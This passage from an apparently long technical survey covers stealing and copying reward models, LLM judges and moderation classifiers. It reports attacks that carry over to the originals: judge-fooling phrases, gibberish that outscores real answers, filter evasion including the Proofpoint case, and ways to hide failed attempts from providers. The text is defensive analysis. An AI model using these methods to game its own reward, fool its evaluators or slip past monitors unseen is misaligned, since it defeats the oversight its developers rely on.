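| 100,000 | 88.1% |

Making the network larger than 98 million parameters didn't help either, which suggests that the samples had little more to reveal.

Beigi and colleagues had unusually good conditions for inferring a reward. They could sample the model from immediately before preference training, and the only training after that point used a single reward. They don't report separate results for manipulative or unusual responses.

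In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) inferred an interpretable reward from expert demonstrations. Their aim was to train better models, not to uncover a hidden reward. In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated a usable safety reward from an aligned model's outputs.

### Compared with querying a scoring model directly

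Someone who can query a scoring model should normally do that rather than infer the reward from a chat model trained on it. They can get a score for any text, including strange responses that the scoring model may score wrongly. A chat model generates its own text, which reveals little about how the scoring model would rate responses the chat model would never write.

Direct querying also seems to need less data. JudgeStealer's surrogate matched GPT-5.4's choice in 77% to 78% of pairs after training on about 600 scores, while Beigi and colleagues needed 5,000 pairs to reach 80%. This is only a rough comparison because the two studies used different victims and test responses. But sampling from an open model takes only computing time, and the provider can't limit or monitor it.

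Inferring a reward from a chat model can work even when the reward model has no public interface, which is the method's main advantage. It is most practical for open models whose developers publish both the earlier and finished versions. For a closed chat model, an attacker would usually lack the earlier version and recover a blend of several training stages. The studies that checked their results against a known reward all used open models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show that anyone can recover the reward behind a leading commercial chat model.

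## Do flaws found in a copied reward model work on the original?

Some flaws found in a copied reward model also exist in the original, but the copy makes mistakes of its own too, and text that exploits those will fail against the original. Nobody appears to have published a full test on a closed commercial reward model. The evidence comes from open models and from experiments in which one reward model stands in for the original.

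Reward models have flaws worth searching for. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the reward model that ranked first on a leading public benchmark. One version of their method produced gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers in 97.6% of cases, and another did so in 100%. Random gibberish scored badly. They used the model's own scores throughout the search, but an attacker with a faithful copy could run the same search in private.

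### Quality, inherited flaws and copying errors

Let q be a response's real quality and f the victim's error in judging it, so that the victim's score is v = q + f. The copy adds an error e of its own, so its score is

s = v + e = q + f + e.

An attacker who searches the copy sees only its score, s. A high s can come from a good response, a flaw the copy inherited from the original, or a mistake that only the copy makes.

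As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose real quality (q), the victim's flaws (f) and the copy's errors (e) are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25. On average, each term then contributes to a high total score s in proportion to its variance. If a response scores 3 points above average on the copy, on average 2 of those points come from real quality, 0.5 from the victim's flaws and 0.5 from the copy's errors. The victim would score it about 2.5 points above average.

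An attacker wants responses that score higher without being better. Among responses of equal quality, the copy's scores differ only because of f, the original's flaws, and e, the copy's own errors. In this example f and e vary equally, so only half of any score gain on the copy carries over to the original.

With these variances, the copy and the victim would prefer the same response in about 87% of randomly chosen pairs, which is the top of the range that JudgeStealer's small surrogates reached. Changing only the variance of e gives the following results:

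| Pairs on which copy and victim agree | Variance of e | Share of the gain that carries over, at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.25 | 17% |
| 87% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.03 | 89% |

Even if a copy picks the same winning response as the original three times out of four, five sixths of the undeserved score that a search finds in the copy would be the copy's own error. Much of the agreement comes from both models rewarding quality.

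Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A copy may exaggerate the victim's peculiarities, or it may smooth them out, as JudgeLM partly did with GPT-4's sensitivity to answer order. If it smooths them out, e tends to be negative where f is positive. Because f and e have equal variances here, half of the gain on the copy carries over to the victim in either case, but the size of the gain on the copy changes. Roughly one response in 740 scores at least three standard deviations above the average for its quality on the copy. A response at that threshold gains 1.06 points on the victim if the errors are independent, 0.75 if their correlation is −0.5, and 1.30 if it is +0.5.

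The copy's errors are also likely to be larger on unusual text, which a search for the highest scores tends to find. If the variance of e rose to 2.25 on such text, only a tenth of the gain would carry over to the original.

### How far a search on a copy pays off

The closest measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), although the study's purpose was to find out what happens when developers optimize too hard against an imperfect reward model. Buying enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the standard for what counted as good. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on 90% of the labels.

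This setup is structured like an extraction. The gold model is the victim model, which is queried for pairwise preferences, and each proxy is a surrogate trained on the results.

Gao and colleagues then looked for responses that the proxy scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them. They searched by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the response the proxy scores highest out of n, and by reinforcement learning on the proxy's scores. They measured the strength of the search by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for 10 responses, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000.

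The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For each method, a simple formula fitted the gold score, with the starting model's score set to zero. The other rows of the table follow from these formulas by algebra.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Value of d at the peak | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
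| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Value of d at which the gain is gone | α / β | exp(α/β) |

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score rises, and β how strongly it then falls. Both vary by method and by proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.2 in best-of-n sampling, for example, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses. It would fall back to its starting value at about 200 billion responses. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

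When the gold score starts to fall, a developer's training has gone wrong, and an attacker who searches the copy any harder will get text that scores worse on the victim. The experiment can't show how much of the earlier rise came from exploiting the gold model's own flaws rather than from real gains in quality, because Gao and colleagues treated the gold score as the truth.

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α was the same for every size of proxy, but β shrank as proxies grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made almost no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons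 withstand the same amount of searching, whatever their size and number of labels.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single results are erratic. For one riddle in the paper, the response the proxy scored highest had a gold score of 0.48 when chosen from 10 responses, −0.34 when chosen from 100, and 0.55 when chosen from 30,000. An attacker who can still query the victim can test candidates individually instead of relying on averages. If one candidate in ten also works on the victim, finding one takes ten queries on average.

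An attacker who still had access could also repair the copy by using the victim model to label the texts that the search finds. Gao and colleagues analysed the equivalent step for developers who collect fresh human feedback as they train. They predicted, but didn't test, that splitting a reinforcement-learning search of length d into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k if α and β stay constant and the distances add up across rounds. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gold score.

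They also compared their results with the variance calculation above. If the errors were independent and normal, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. It fell, so the real errors must behave differently. They attribute this mainly to text outside the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. The even split in the illustration is therefore probably too generous to an attacker who searches hard.

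These results could be too favourable to the copier because all of the models came from the GPT-3 family. Gao and colleagues warn that the reward models may resemble one another closely. In a real extraction, a copier who builds on a different family from the victim's might reach the peak sooner.

### Newer results on labels and search

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with current models and worked out how the peak depends on the number of labels. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. Their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they searched through up to 8,192 responses.

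The peak gold score grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a formula using log M itself and 57.1% for a straight line. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

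Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simplified model in which finding a good response is like picking the largest of many normal random numbers. The expected maximum rises very slowly as the set grows, and the copier can only choose sensibly among responses that the labels give some information about. They prove that the gain is at most about σ√(2 · min{K, log(pM)}), where σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the KL divergence and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Searching harder, which increases K, stops helping once K passes log(pM). In best-of-n sampling, K is roughly log n − 1, so a copier gains little by searching through many more candidates per prompt than pM, the number of relevant comparisons used to train the copy.

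An attacker can therefore get much of the possible gain from a small number of queries, but even a very large number won't make the copy safe to search without limit.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss from optimising a proxy instead of the true reward grows exponentially as the proxy's error increases or the KL penalty weakens. Over-optimisation also affects process reward models, which score each step of a solution. According to *Reward Under Attack* (2026), language models trained on such scores reached near-perfect ratings while the accuracy of their answers stagnated, and part of the gain in ratings came from stylistic shortcuts.

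### Attacks that carried over

Researchers have copied simpler text models, attacked the copies and tested whether the same attacks worked on the originals. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied four BERT classifiers that judged sentiment or topic. They used the copies' weights to find small typing errors that changed the copies' answers, then gave the misspelled texts to the originals. The table shows how often the originals got those texts wrong. The smaller query budget equals the number of examples in the original's training data.

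| Victim's task | Smaller budget | Five times as many queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Trustpilot reviews | 48.6% | 47.3% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 35.5% | 43.3% |
| Topic of news stories | 47.5% | 53.6% |
| Topic of blog posts | 64.9% | 76.5% |

With the smaller budget, the best of three methods that did not use the copy's weights reached 18.5% to 52.9%, depending on the task.

He and colleagues also varied the architecture. When the victim and the copy were both the large version of BERT, 59.3% of the attacks on the news classifier carried over. When the victim was the smaller version and the copy the larger one, 37.2% did. Yet the copies were almost equally accurate, at 91.0% and 90.7%, so accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to how many attacks will carry over.

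Attacks can also carry over to models that nobody has copied. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that raise an LLM judge's score when added to the end of any text, because they worried that people might cheat in exams marked by a judge or manipulate a benchmark. They found the phrases on the three-billion-parameter model FlanT5, using 40 summaries and 24 chatbot replies. Adding a four-word phrase raised FlanT5's average score for the overall quality of the replies from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5, and its score for the summaries from 3.73 to 4.74.

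The researchers then tried the phrases on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 without adapting them. Every judge was very susceptible when scoring how well a reply continued a conversation, and some gave top marks whatever the text said. Phrases aimed at overall quality worked less well on the stronger judges, and results for summaries were mixed. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases than to longer ones. Raina and colleagues suggest that the longer phrases may have overfitted to FlanT5, in which case the extra words exploited errors specific to that surrogate.

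FlanT5 wasn't trained on the other judges' answers, so it wasn't a copy of any of them. The phrases must have worked because different language models share some flaws. A surrogate trained on a victim's answers should have those flaws and some that are specific to the victim.

Two newer studies also attacked a surrogate that wasn't a copy. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), researchers altered figures in scientific papers to raise the papers' scores from AI reviewers. With the stronger of two methods, figures altered to fool one seven-billion-parameter model raised scores from others of that size by 9.8 to 12.5 points on average. On models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, the increase was 7.4 to 8.9 points. Larger models were thus only modestly more resistant, though images are easier to adjust in tiny steps than text is.

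*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) studies models that judge their own responses and train on those judgments. The researchers developed attacks on a surrogate model, then used them on Llama-3.1-8B without querying it first. Attacks developed on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B transferred better than those developed on Qwen2.5-7B, so being from the same model family as the target mattered more than being close to it in size.

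### Why related models share flaws

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, offer an explanation for the family effect. They trained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then turned each version into five reward models, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size.

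On ordinary test data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models built on different versions of T5 each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. When one reward model picked a response, those built on other versions of T5 scored it much lower, while those built on the same version tended to overrate it too. Some flaws evidently come from the underlying language model, so a copier who starts from the same public model as the victim would get those flaws without querying the victim's reward model.

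Other flaws appeared in every version of T5. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, about half its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries grew to twice their previous length and contained longer passages copied from the source. The reward models had apparently all learned the same error from the same preferences. These flaws are the most likely to carry over from a copy to the original, and they are also the easiest to find without a copy.

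Some flaws, at the other extreme, belong to a single model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for these by training a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. In one experiment, both reward models had eight billion parameters and were trained on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They differed only in the order of their training data.

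For all 128 test prompts, the search found a response that the first model scored above average and the gold model scored in its bottom 5%. Simply pushing the first model's score too high did this for only 1.3% of prompts. If the first model were a copy and the gold model the victim, these responses would exploit the copy but score very poorly on the victim. Because the search was designed to find disagreements, the 100% rate doesn't measure how often an ordinary search would fail, but it does show that a model trained on another's preferences can have many flaws that the other lacks.

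Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading open reward models from NVIDIA and Skywork, with up to 340 billion parameters, and succeeded more than 80% of the time. The weaknesses included high scores for responses with random text in the middle.

Attackers could reduce error by training several copies and averaging their scores. In the illustration, averaging five copies with independent errors would cut the variance of e from 0.25 to 0.05 and raise the share that carries over from 50% to 83%. But copies often share errors, as Huang and colleagues' three surrogate judges did, and averaging doesn't remove shared errors.

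### A second scoring model that nobody can query

A provider can keep a second scoring model private and use it to check the first. Since outsiders never see the second model's scores, a copy of the first contains no information about flaws that only the second model has. In the illustration, text that gains one point on the copy without being any better gains half a point on the victim. On a second model whose errors are unrelated to the victim's, it gains nothing on average. If the second model's errors had the same variance as the victim's and a correlation of 0.5 with them, the text would gain a quarter of a point on the second model.

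The second model should therefore differ from the first in its underlying language model and in its preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their trained chatbots and summarisers twice, once with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences and once with PaLM 2, a general language model that hadn't seen those preferences. The PaLM 2 judgements showed more cases in which further training had made the responses worse.

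Large disagreements between two reward models are a better warning of a low gold score than small ones. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of the disagreement and the gold score for ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for the responses that their search produced. A provider could set aside texts on which the two models differ sharply and ignore smaller differences.

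The second model stays private only if its scores don't affect what customers see. If the provider returned the average of the two models' scores, or withheld the score whenever they differed, a surrogate trained on those responses would learn the combined behaviour of both models.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the ensemble grows, the result of training on the average approaches the result of training on the scoring pattern the models share, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. Training on that shared pattern is as good as training on the true reward if the models' errors cancel out, but adding more models doesn't remove a bias they all share.

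Ensembles had a modest measured benefit. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then counted how often the pick beat a summary from the starting model. A single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five built on the same version of T5 won 87.3%, and an ensemble of five built on different versions won 90%. The ensembles didn't prevent the lists or the long summaries. Training five language models from scratch is also expensive.

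If a provider offers the ensemble to customers, someone can copy its average score like any other score. The ensemble helps by leaving fewer flaws for the copy to inherit. If it had five models with independent flaws, the variance of f in the illustration would fall from 0.25 to 0.05, and only a sixth of the gain on a copy would carry over. If half of the original variance came from flaws that all five models shared, 37.5% of the gain would carry over.

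### Retraining and comparisons

The provider can also search for flaws, and because it searches the original model, every flaw it finds is in the original. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the responses they had found to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary response, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked. Developers could also train a language model against the new reward model for three times as many steps before its responses began to deteriorate.

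This removes only the kinds of flaw that the search can find. The search relied on disagreement between two reward models, so it would miss anything that both overrated. It also produced only readable text, so a model repaired this way might still overrate the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues discovered.

Changing the format of the judgments is an easier remedy. Raina and colleagues found that their phrases barely worked when FlanT5 compared two texts instead of scoring one. A four-word phrase raised a text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. However, comparing every pair takes many more calls to the model. Raina and colleagues also tried to detect the phrases by flagging text to which a language model assigned a low probability. On a set in which half the texts contained a phrase, this achieved F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.82, compared with 0.67 for flagging every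 text. Switching to another judge does not reliably solve the problem either. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports tests of 15 attacks and eight defences on ten judges, in which no family of models was robust throughout.

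## Does a copied moderation classifier make evasion easier?

A copy helps most when an attacker wants to get many texts past a filter, or would lose access after a few failed attempts. Someone who needs to get only one message through can often do it without a copy by changing the message until it passes. In experiments on ordinary image and text classifiers, inputs developed on a copy fooled the original from about a fifth of the time to nearly always. Researchers also used a copy against a commercial email filter in 2019.

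### Searching on the filter itself

In a direct attack, the attacker sends a text to the classifier, sees whether it passes, changes it and tries again. Yes/no answers are enough for this. If each new version has a 1% chance of passing, the attacker needs 100 tries on average. Scores speed up the search because they show which changes brought a blocked text closer to passing.

Direct attacks, which don't require a copy of the classifier, have worked on commercial systems. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes one on Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service, that succeeded with few queries and only partial information about the service's output. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case in which a red team (testers who play the attacker) used software that kept altering an image and querying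 a classifier until it misclassified the image. In another case, researchers turned on detailed logging in Cylance's malware detector and used the logged scores to work out how to disguise malware.

A direct attacker also learns immediately whether a text evades the classifier. An attacker with a copy has to allow for the copy's errors, described in the previous section, and for any changes the provider has made since the copy was trained.

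The main disadvantage of a direct attack is that the provider sees every attempt. In the example above, it would typically see dozens of blocked texts before a very similar one got through.

### Searching on a copy

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can search privately for text that evades it, then submit only that text to the original. The copy gives a score for any text, even if the original returns only yes or no.

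Suppose that training the copy takes B queries, that a share t of the texts developed on it also pass the original, and that a direct attack takes q queries per success. To get n texts through, the attacker needs on average

direct attack: n · q queries,

attack with a copy: B + n/t queries.

The copy therefore saves queries only if n is greater than B / (q − 1/t). For example, if B is 5,000, t is 50% and q is 100, the copy starts to save queries after about 51 successful texts. A single successful text would take 5,002 queries with the copy and 100 without it.

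The number of blocked attempts can matter more than the total number of queries. Suppose the provider suspends an account after 5% of blocks, chosen at random. An attacker without a copy who has a 1% chance of success per try has a 4.95% chance of suspension on each try, and about a 17% chance of getting a text through before suspension. For an attacker who uses a copy to find texts that pass half the time, the chance is about 95%. The queries used to train the copy could also lead to suspensions, but they needn't resemble the final text, and the attacker can send them from other accounts.

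### Image classifiers copied from labels alone

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) were the first to demonstrate this approach in practice against remotely hosted neural networks. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier for them without revealing its design. The service returned only a label for each image.

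The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and had MetaMind's classifier label them. They trained a copy on the labeled images, used it to find the changes to the images that most affected the copy's answers, and had the classifier label the changed images. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds.

The finished copy read only 67% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's classifier. Yet when the researchers used the copy to alter 10,000 test images while keeping the digits readable to people, MetaMind's classifier got 78.72% of them wrong. Using a second copy, which started from 150 of the dataset's own test images, raised the error rate to 84.24%.

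In a similar experiment with traffic signs, a copy with 60% accuracy produced attacks that worked at least about as well as those from copies with 71% accuracy. The copy evidently has to respond to small changes to the input in roughly the same way as the original, but it doesn't have to be good at the task.

Papernot and colleagues repeated the digit attack on classifiers they had trained through Amazon and Google. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, which they discarded. The table shows how often each classifier misclassified the altered images when the copy was a simple logistic regression. Both classifiers misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits.

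| Queries used to train the copy | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with a more economical choice of images | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |

With 800 training queries, the researchers produced about 9,600 images that fooled Amazon's classifier, or 12 per query. A direct attack would have required a separate search for each image.

These results are less alarming for text filters than they look. The classifiers were hosted commercially, but the researchers had trained them on a standard set of digits, and nobody was relying on them. An attacker can slightly change every pixel of an image and leave it readable, but text has no equivalent to this. The percentages also count any wrong digit as a success, whereas someone evading a filter needs one particular mistake.

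### Text classifiers and the value of scores

The attacks on copied text classifiers by He and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, are closer to moderation. The researchers trained their copies on public reviews or news stories rather than the victims' own training texts. They also tested victims that returned only labels. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their figures for copies trained on probabilities, assuming a direct attack would take 100 queries per success.

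| Victim's task | Training queries | Errors on unaltered texts | Errors on altered texts, copy trained on probabilities | Errors on altered texts, copy trained on labels | Successes before the copy saves queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | 14.5% | 48.6% | 40.2% | about 230 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 520,000 | 4.4% | 35.5% | 21.6% | about 5,400 |
| Topic of news stories | 112,000 | 5.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | about 1,100 |
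| Topic of blog posts | 7,098 | 2.9% | 64.9% | 51.4% | about 70 |

Withholding the probabilities reduced the attack's success by 8 to 15 percentage points but didn't stop it. The copies' accuracy fell by less than three points in every case, so a provider who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the benefit.

The Yelp classifier chooses between positive and negative, so it is the most similar of the four to a filter that allows or blocks text. It was also the hardest to fool. With access only to its labels, an attacker would have to submit between four and five altered texts for each success. The success rate on Trustpilot is inflated because the victim classifier already got one in seven unaltered reviews wrong.

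The queries would cost between $7.10 and $520 at Google's prices for similar services, according to an estimate by He and colleagues. An attacker might manage with fewer. Using a tenth of the queries lowered the accuracy of the copied Yelp classifier by less than two percentage points, but the copied blog classifier's accuracy fell sharply to 37% with only about 700 queries.

The share of attacks that carried over fell more when the copy and the original were built on different language models. It was 27.7% to 36.4% when the news classifier was built on RoBERTa or XLNet and the copy on BERT, compared with the 47.5% in the table.

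All the attacks in the study started from a copy, so the study doesn't show how well a direct search on the same classifiers would have worked.

### The copying of Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint sells an email filter to companies and universities. The filter recorded its spam scores in each email's header, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. Customers could use the scores in their own systems, and Stanford University IT's *Proofpoint Improves Spam Filtering* explained where users could find them. Stanford dropped only messages that the filter scored as 100% certain to be spam, and sent those between 50% and 99% to the junk folder. A modest change in score could therefore determine whether a user saw a message.

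Outsiders could sometimes see the scores too. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the scores could leak through bounce messages, which a mail server returns when an address doesn't exist. If a customer's own server created the bounce after Proofpoint's filter had scored the email, the header containing the scores could go back to the sender.

Security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented an attack based on this leak at the DerbyCon conference in 2019. They published the code and the scored datasets in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019). PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces MITRE's record of the case, classes it as an exercise by researchers at Silent Break Security, not a criminal attack.

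According to MITRE, the researchers noticed the scores in the headers, sent many emails through the filter to collect more, and trained a copy on the results. They then searched the copy offline to find what influenced its scores, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

The copy was a simple neural network that used the words in an email and ignored their order. The researchers trained it to predict "mlxlogscore", one of several related scores in the headers. This score usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails.

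The US government's vulnerability database lists the problem as CVE-2019-20634. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, published on 30 March 2020, covers versions of Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. It describes how an attacker could copy the classifier and use the copy to write emails that score better.

Proofpoint accepted that all versions of Email Protection were affected, but disputed how much the attack achieved. The score the researchers copied was an intermediate result of an older spam engine called MLX, and the product didn't use it directly to block email. Most customers also ran a newer engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint argued that a copy made from one batch of scores couldn't keep up with this. It added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that the copied engine played no part in detecting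 viruses or other malware.

The accounts differ on whether better scores got emails past the filter. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, says an email's overall score decides whether the filter labels it as spam, and MITRE concludes that the researchers' emails bypassed the system. If Proofpoint is right, a better "mlxlogscore" at most made delivery more likely. None of these records gives the number of emails tested or the share that got through, so the case shows that the researchers could improve their scores on a live filter, but not how reliably they could evade it.

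Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It assumed a small loss of confidentiality and no effect on the product's integrity, so the rating reflects the leaked scores but not the possibility that more malicious email would arrive. Proofpoint recommended that customers reject emails to nonexistent addresses before those emails reached any server that would create a bounce. Customers could also stop adding the score header, which the company said would not make the filter less effective.

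MITRE also records a case in which researchers copied a Kaspersky malware detector without seeing any scores. They scanned harmful and clean files with the detector, trained a copy on its verdicts, and used the copy to disguise malware. Most of the disguised files evaded the real detector.

### Recent results on language models

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares evading a commercial moderation service directly with using a copy to evade it. Such a test could start with Yao and colleagues' copies of the guardrails in ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. However, those copies were more permissive than the originals on jailbreak prompts, so text that got past them could still fail on the real system.

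The closest recent figures come from related tasks. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested inputs developed on three simple kinds of surrogate against language models that classify network traffic. In two of the settings, 29% to 57% of the inputs fooled the language models. The kind of surrogate made little difference. The surrogates appear to have been ordinary classifiers rather than copies of the language models, so building them may have taken no queries to those models.

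In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of surrogate, built from part of a language model's network to approximate how the model decides what to refuse. Promptfoo, which maintains a database of language-model vulnerabilities, reports that attacks on this surrogate succeeded much more often than attacks on the whole model. Building this surrogate requires the model's weights, so the result applies to open models and not to services that outsiders can only query.

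### Does hardening the filter help?

Developers can harden a classifier with adversarial training, in which the training data also includes correctly labeled inputs designed to fool the classifier. Papernot and colleagues tested this on their own digit classifier. Each strength in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The last two columns show how often attacks fooled the hardened classifier.

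| Strength of attacks used in training | Strength of attacks tested | Attacks developed on the original's weights | Attacks developed on a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With weak hardening, attackers did better with a copy than with the original's own weights. The attack follows the slope of a classifier's output to find changes to an image that cause a mistake. Weak hardening had flattened the slopes near the training images without removing the mistakes further away, a problem the researchers call gradient masking. The copy reproduced the mistakes but still had usable slopes. The attack took only one step along the slope, so a more thorough search using the original's weights would probably have found more of the mistakes.

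Strong hardening worked much better. Copy-based attacks of the strength it was designed for almost never succeeded. Stronger ones succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with 43% to 76% against an unhardened digit classifier, depending on the design of the copy. The training method also matters. When the researchers added a large batch of altered images to the training data of a Google-hosted classifier, instead of generating new ones throughout training, copy-based attacks fooled it every time.

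Hardening can also make a classifier easier to copy. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (*Careful What You Wish For*, 2022) copied ordinary and hardened versions of several image classifiers, including one that read house numbers in street photographs. They queried that classifier with unrelated public images. With 15,000 queries, the copy of the ordinary version matched its output on 57.5% of test images, while copies of the hardened versions matched theirs on 59.7% to 65.8%. With 50,000 queries, most of the gap had closed, with 84.8% agreement for the ordinary version and 84.6% to 87.4% for the hardened ones.

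Copies of hardened classifiers also inherited some of the hardening, so altered images fooled them less often than they fooled copies of ordinary classifiers. This helps a thief who wants a robust classifier, but it is less clear that it helps someone planning to evade the original, because although a more faithful copy is a better guide to the original's flaws, a hardened original has fewer of them. Khaled and colleagues measured how well the copies resisted attacks, but did not measure whether attacks developed on the copies fooled the originals.

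For a provider worried about evasion, strong hardening looks worthwhile because it makes attacks developed on a copy fail much more often, while making the model only slightly easier to copy. However, both studies used images, and hardening a text filter requires anticipating changes of wording, which are harder to enumerate than changes to pixels.

### What the provider no longer sees

Even when a copy doesn't reduce the number of queries, it changes which queries the provider sees. Suppose an attacker wants to get 1,000 texts past a filter. At a 1% success rate, a direct attack leaves about 99,000 blocked texts in the provider's logs, many of them close variants of one another. If the attacker first develops the texts on a copy and half of them then pass the real filter, the attack leaves about 1,000 blocked texts, and the attacker can make them all different.

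The logs also contain the queries used to train the copy, but these may have been sent months earlier and look like ordinary reviews or encyclopedia sentences. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, which makes that preparation difficult to counter.

An attacker can sometimes hide failed attempts from a company without copying the classifier. If the company screens messages with a public moderation service, the attacker can test text on that service from a separate account. The company then sees only the finished text, but the service's provider still sees every attempt. If the attacker tests on a copy instead, neither the company nor the provider sees those attempts.

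A provider can make some of this activity visible again by changing the filter often, as Proofpoint did. Each change makes the copy less accurate, so the attacker must either accept that more texts will be blocked or query the filter again for new training data.

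## What else does a copy give its holder?

A copied scoring model can still score text, so its holder can use the scores to train another model, evaluate outputs cheaply, or study the policy and preferences behind the original. The best-known allegation in this area involves training. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a reward model.

### The grading queries attributed to DeepSeek

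Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. Some were requests for Claude to grade responses against a rubric. Others were meant to capture its reasoning or to produce censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic said it had high confidence in the attribution and had identified specific researchers at DeepSeek from request metadata.

Anthropic gave no example of a grading query and didn't disclose how many of the exchanges involved grading, what the rubrics covered, or whether DeepSeek trained a lasting copy on the scores. Even a small share of grading queries could be enough for a rough copy. If one exchange in 250 had been a grading query, DeepSeek would have collected 600 scores, as many as JudgeStealer used to copy GPT-5.4's preferences.

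DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Babu's Reuters report, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes grading by two more Chinese companies, Zhipu and Xiaomi. It also describes a much larger DeepSeek campaign but mentions no grading in it. The totals below include every kind of exchange.

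| Company | When | Exchanges | Grading that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February 2026 | over 150,000 | scoring against rubrics, for reinforcement learning |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | judging the quality of certain answers |
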